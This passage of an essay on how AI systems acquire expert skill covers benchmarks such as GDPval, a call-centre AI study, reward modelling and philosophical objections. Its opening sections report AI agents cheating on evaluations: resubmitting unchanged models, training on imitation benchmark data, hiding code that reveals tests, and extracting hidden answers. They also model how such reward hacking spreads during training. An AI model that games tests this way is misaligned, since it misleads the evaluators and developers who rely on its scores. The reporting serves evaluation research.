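The study also tested whether an expert's suggestion helps. The agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. But all the agents had read a survey of the published research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used a single published technique. In one run without the survey, the score for sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. So the agents did well without personal guidance but still relied on what experts had written.

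People also had to design the competition. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so someone had to choose a varied set of benchmarks that covered the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they checked. In most cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, and in others it made training data that imitated the benchmark. The results apply only to problems that already have benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues do not claim the methods would work for research that is hard to score.

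### Who decides what counts as success?

The research organisation METR faced this question in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

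METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
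|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

METR was assessing a finished model. A mistake in the score does more damage during training, because the model learns whatever the score rewards. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time and cheating succeeds 90% of the time, but the model cheats in only 2% of its attempts. About 27% of its successes then come from cheating. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of methods in its successes, it will cheat in about 27% of its attempts in the next round and 87% in the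 round after that.

A reviewer who catches 90% of cheating attempts slows this down but doesn't stop it, because cheating would still succeed 9% of the time, compared with 5% for honest work. She would have to catch more than about 94% of attempts before cheating succeeded less often than honest work.

Silver and Sutton expect problems of this kind and propose a reward that people can adjust. A network would choose which signals to reward according to the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would then be used to correct those choices. They compare this to the way people revise a target when others start to game it, and concede that the method offers no guarantee. It depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and a user may be satisfied with a bad result, as when a tutor does a pupil's homework for him.

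### From the method to the score

Even when experts no longer have to supply the method, scoring the results may still depend on their knowledge, to a degree that varies with the task. In Go, the rules are enough to determine the score. Proof-checking software can assess an argument as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly. The robots needed a page of criteria for each task and a person to judge every attempt, and the automated researchers needed several benchmarks for each behaviour and a check for cheating.

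Learning from outcomes also requires that failures be tolerable. When a robot drops a phone case, an operator only has to reset the task, but a surgical robot could not learn by making thousands of unsupervised attempts on patients. It would have to practise on models or in simulation, and someone with surgical knowledge would have to decide whether these were realistic enough.

Experts also cannot fully specify the score in advance. A programmer would probably not think to forbid a machine from extracting the hidden answers, but she would recognise the cheat at once if she saw it. This ability to recognise cheating is the part of her tacit knowledge that a machine still needs when it learns from outcomes, and she may be able to supply it only by inspecting what the machine has done.

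## How much expert skill do trained systems show, and what is missing?

Most of the evidence about how skilled trained systems are comes from experts inspecting finished work, which suits some skills better than others. An accountant can judge a spreadsheet without watching anyone make it, but a tutor's decision to keep quiet for a minute leaves nothing to inspect. Results about a system's skill therefore depend on whether researchers measured individual pieces of work or a worker's conduct over time.

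### Learning from the best workers in a call centre

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large business-software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. During 2020 and 2021 the company gave some agents a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that read the conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

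The tool's makers combined several signals that experts can supply. They trained it on past chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. They also trained it to favour empathetic replies. Nobody had to write down what top performers did differently, although part of it is easy to describe. The best agents ask more questions before offering a solution.

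Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average, a rise of 0.30 from 1.97. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

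Managers decided who got the tool and when, so the main comparison was not a randomised experiment. But agents on the same team got the tool at different times, and several statistical methods and a small randomised trial before the main roll-out gave similar results.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the best workers' habits to others. Their text analysis suggests that low-skill agents began to write more like high-skill ones. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. This was true of agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had often ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that people learnt something from the tool.

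It is harder to show that the agents learnt from the top performers, because the study only compared agents with and without the tool. It did not test a tool trained without the top performers' chats. The tool also supplied links to technical documents and fluent English, which would have helped beginners most regardless of whose chats it was trained on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments in which general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT also helped the weakest participants most, although nobody had trained those systems on the best workers at the task.

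The study does measure conduct over time, since it covers whole conversations and months of work, but it measures the conduct of human agents using the tool. The agents chose which suggestions to follow, and on average they followed only 38% of them. On some subjects the tool had too little data to suggest anything.

### Comparing finished work with an expert's

In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, models do tasks without a human worker, and professionals judge the results. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers. The recruits had 14 years' experience on average, and each wrote up a task from their own work, with a request, any files it required and the finished product. Other experts reviewed every task, usually several times, and the writers revised it.

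A model's score is the share of comparisons in which an expert in the same occupation judged its work to be as good as a human professional's or better. A comparison took over an hour. The experts weren't told which work was the model's, but some of the models' work contained clues, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

At the launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product and its rivals', but the increase in seven months is too large to dismiss.

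The available ratings for more recent models no longer involve a human standard, so they don't show how the models compare with professionals such as lawyers or nurses. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models on the GDPval tasks and rates them by blind comparisons with one another. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model.

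Newer models do not always do better at this work. On an earlier version of the same test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on other tests of business tasks. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have checked its work less. Checking had helped GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues found stray black squares in more than half of its PDF files. A prompt that told the model to look over its pages before submitting them, as a professional would, got rid of the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

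Even when a model scores highly, experts are still needed to check its work. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's version took 109. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert who checked each result, and redid the task whenever the result fell short of her own standard, would have finished only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Even if she never had to redo the work, spending 109 minutes checking each result would limit her to about 3.7 times her unaided speed.

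GDPval measures isolated deliverables. It excludes tasks that involve "extensive tacit knowledge" or communication between people, and each request contains the whole context, which a professional would normally have to find. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The experiment covered only GPT-5, so later models may do better. But the 84.9% comes from the fully specified version, so it doesn't measure the skills that the benchmark leaves out.

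Another benchmark from about the same time produced much lower scores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of the projects. Both benchmarks used isolated deliverables, so conduct over time can't explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer, and many required visual or technical files that the models of 2025 handled badly. Several newer generations have replaced the models tested, but the two figures are still a good reason not to treat a score on one set of tasks as the level of skill in an occupation.

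### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing judgement over a long piece of work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two machine-learning projects that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the questions.

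This differs sharply from the competition at Anthropic in which the same model outperformed human researchers. There the agents were trying to raise a score and could see it after every attempt. In open-ended research, someone has to judge which experiment is worth doing and whether the result answers the question. Agents that can write and run all the code may still be poor at these judgments.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a whole project, but the evaluation covered only the final output, so it doesn't show where a good researcher would have acted differently. The study also includes only two cases. People who have spent months on a question may be hard on an approach that isn't theirs, though they are also best placed to notice a result that only looks convincing.

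### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Some philosophers and sociologists expect machines to lack something even when their work passes inspection. Collins expects them to lack collective tacit knowledge, which he locates in society rather than in any one person. Balancing on a bicycle is a matter of physics and muscles, and a machine can learn it. Riding through city traffic also requires knowing how people there give way, what a driver's glance means and which rules everyone ignores. These conventions vary between cities and change over time, and Collins thinks people can learn them and keep up with them only by living among others who share them.

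Language models learn from a community through its writing. They can pick up the conventions of a polite refusal from millions of letters and emails without anyone having to list them. Text also contains arguments about what counts as good work, complaints about people who broke the unwritten rules, and advice to newcomers.

Collins himself supplied some of the best evidence for this reply. He spent years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not tell them apart, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which a person can gain by mastering a community's language without sharing its practice.

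However, Collins learnt the language in conversation, where people could correct him, whereas a model learns most of it from a written record. That record leaves out whatever the community never writes down. A firm's staff may all know that a certain client's "urgent" means next week, without anyone having written it down. The record also stops at some date, while the conventions keep changing.

The call-centre study raises a practical version of this worry. The best agents came to follow the tool's suggestions as readily as everyone else, although it slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Later versions of the tool were trained on those chats, so if the best agents stop working out their own answers, the tool will have fewer new solutions to learn from when the software or the tax rules change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline, but their study covered a period of months.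 This evidence suggests that a model can absorb much of a community's knowledge without belonging to it, as long as the community keeps producing that knowledge independently.

### Does skill without rules count against neural networks?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that artificial intelligence was bound to fail at skilled work. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people become experts. A beginning driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice she learns to recognise whole situations. Once she is an expert, she feels when to change gear and no longer applies a rule about speed.

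The brothers wanted to show that experts could perform without deliberate reasoning, so they asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. With so little attention to spare, he can hardly have been working through rules and consequences.

The experiment doesn't rule out that Kaplan was following rules unconsciously. Even if the brothers were right, their conclusion is an argument against rule-based programs such as MYCIN, but not against a neural network, which learns from examples. If anything, a network that maps a situation directly to a response resembles their description of an expert.

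In 2017, researchers trained a network on 129,450 images of skin lesions, and it learnt to classify new images about as accurately as a dermatologist. No one gave it rules for telling a harmless mole from a cancer. Hansen and Quinon (2023), in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning*, object to the idea that computer scientists had matched years of medical training in an afternoon. The network still depended on experts' judgements, because dermatologists had labelled the images and the researchers had used a great deal of dermatological knowledge to prepare them.

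Another of Dreyfus's arguments does apply to networks. Any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways, and a network will extend it as we do only if it treats the same things as similar. Dreyfus thought our sense of similarity comes from having a human body, with human needs, in a world where things matter to us. For example, a tutor notices a pupil's sigh because she cares whether he gives up.

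The network that learnt to brake when the dashboard light came on supports Dreyfus. It treated the light as the important thing about the scene, which no driver with a pedestrian in front of her would do. The best reply is that having a body may not be the only way to learn to judge similarity as people do. A system that has learnt from an enormous amount of human writing, pictures and choices has a lot of evidence about what people find similar and what they care about. Researchers can measure how well it has learnt this by testing it on cases unlike the training examples. If this reply is right, Dreyfus's point is a warning about where such systems will go wrong, but it doesn't prove that they must.

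### Preferences and the norms of a role

Much of the work on training machines aims to satisfy human preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, and that a machine should instead meet the norms that suit its social role.

A tutor may refuse to give a pupil the answer to his homework, even though he wants it and his tired parents might too. She refuses because her job is to help him learn, not because her own preference is stronger than theirs, and she could explain this if they complained. A reward model trained on comparisons would not capture her reason or who was entitled to decide.

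Using a reward function also means assuming that every pair of options can be compared on one scale. Suppose a doctor is torn between a treatment that respects her patient's wishes and a safer one. If she valued the two exactly equally, making the safer one slightly cheaper should settle the matter, but often she remains just as torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that such values are incommensurable, in which case a single number cannot represent them. The Bradley-Terry model would treat the doctor's hesitation as a near-tie in reward, which implies that a small discount should shift her.

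The strongest reply is that a reward function can score whole histories of conduct and need not measure what the user wants. It can therefore give a low score to any lesson in which the tutor hands over the answer, whatever the pupil prefers. Experts who know the norms can supply the comparisons used in training, and their preferences about conduct will reflect those norms. This kind of training evidently works to some extent, since models learn from such comparisons to refuse some user requests.

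This reply shows that a reward function can contain a norm, but not that a system trained on it will learn the norm. The difference matters when the situation changes. If a pupil has already handed in his work and wants to check it, a tutor who knows the reason for the norm sees at once that she may now give the answer. If the objective stores only the scores, someone has to collect new comparisons for that case.

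Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects agree on the standards for its role. This makes it clear where the standards come from, but it also requires people to state them, and experts' standards are often tacit. In practice, the comparisons and the stated standards may each be needed to correct errors in the other.

### Who counts as an expert?

All of this assumes that we know whose skill the machine should learn. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) looked at how machine-learning researchers had decided this. They searched a large index of computer-science publications for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert", and read the 112 papers that described building a system or part of one.

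The papers in the review often didn't define expertise. They rarely drew on the knowledge of people without formal education or professional certificates in the subject. They also tended to use experts as a source of textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data, which leaves little room for skills that nobody has written down. Because the search covered only titles, the review may have missed papers that describe their experts carefully but don't mention them in the title. Still, one would expect papers with experts in the title to give more detail than most about who those experts were.

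Elsewhere in the field, Díaz and Smith found "expert" applied to people with personal experience of a subject, people with academic training in it, Wikipedia editors, and even the labels in a standard data set whose makers nobody had identified. In one project they cite, different communities of experts gave significantly different labels to the same collection of hate speech. Systems trained on these different labels would all have learnt from experts, but would have classified hate speech differently.

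The studies of work described above also chose their experts differently. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation and a CV showing recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They also interviewed and quizzed candidates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked support agents by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. Each method could miss experts the other would find. An excellent support agent who had never managed anyone might not have qualified for GDPval. An agent who took longer because she taught customers how to avoid the problem next time would have ranked lower, because the ranking didn't count the calls this prevented.

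### What averaging does when experts disagree

Even well-chosen experts disagree, as the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench did. GDPval graders agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. Other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, and they preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings.

Engineers usually handle disagreement among experts by pooling their judgements, which is right if the disagreement is noise. For example, if there is a correct verdict and each of five experts independently reaches it 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

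Experts may also disagree because they have different aims. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that experts in the same circumstances reach different judgements because they have different commitments, such as to efficiency or craftsmanship, and resolve conflicts between those commitments differently. The argument is conceptual and Yuan's model has not yet been validated on data, but the situation it describes is familiar. Asking more experts with each aim will not produce agreement, because none of them is mistaken.

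Pooling data from experts who disagree has a different effect under each type of objective. Suppose 60% of tutors would always ask a stuck pupil a question and 40% would always show a worked example. If a network trained to match them reproduces that mixture, the pupil gets one method or the other by chance, and possibly both in the same lesson.

By the choice formula, a reward model trained on the tutors' comparisons will put the question 0.41 points ahead. It would learn exactly the same gap if every tutor were unsure and chose the question 60% of the time. Training a policy against this reward, with the usual penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, leads in the ideal case to

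$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy becomes $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58, times as likely to ask the question as to show the example. So a 60–40 split among the experts becomes a 98–2 split in the policy's replies. With no penalty, the minority's method disappears. The comparisons also don't record how strongly each side feels. The 40% would vote the same way whether they thought the question was a little less helpful or thought it humiliated a struggling child.

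Averaging marks out of ten has another effect:

| Reply to a stuck pupil | Tutor who favours questions | Tutor who favours examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a searching question | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Shows a full worked example | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Gives a vague hint | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The system learns to give vague hints. These may be a decent compromise, but neither tutor would have chosen them, and the average doesn't measure whether pupils learn anything from them.

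Sometimes no single scale fits a group's preferences, even though every member is consistent. Suppose three editors rank three openings for an article. One ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives all three openings the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair and the objective no longer reflects the editors' clear preferences.

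Engineers can avoid pooling experts' judgements by recording who made each one. If the data also show which school each expert belongs to, a network can learn several schools at once, much as each pilot of 1992 had his own autopilot. A user or institution can then ask for a particular school. This works only if someone collected and kept the experts' names, and if the schools are few enough for each to supply plenty of examples. More training data from these schools won't settle which one a hospital or classroom should use.
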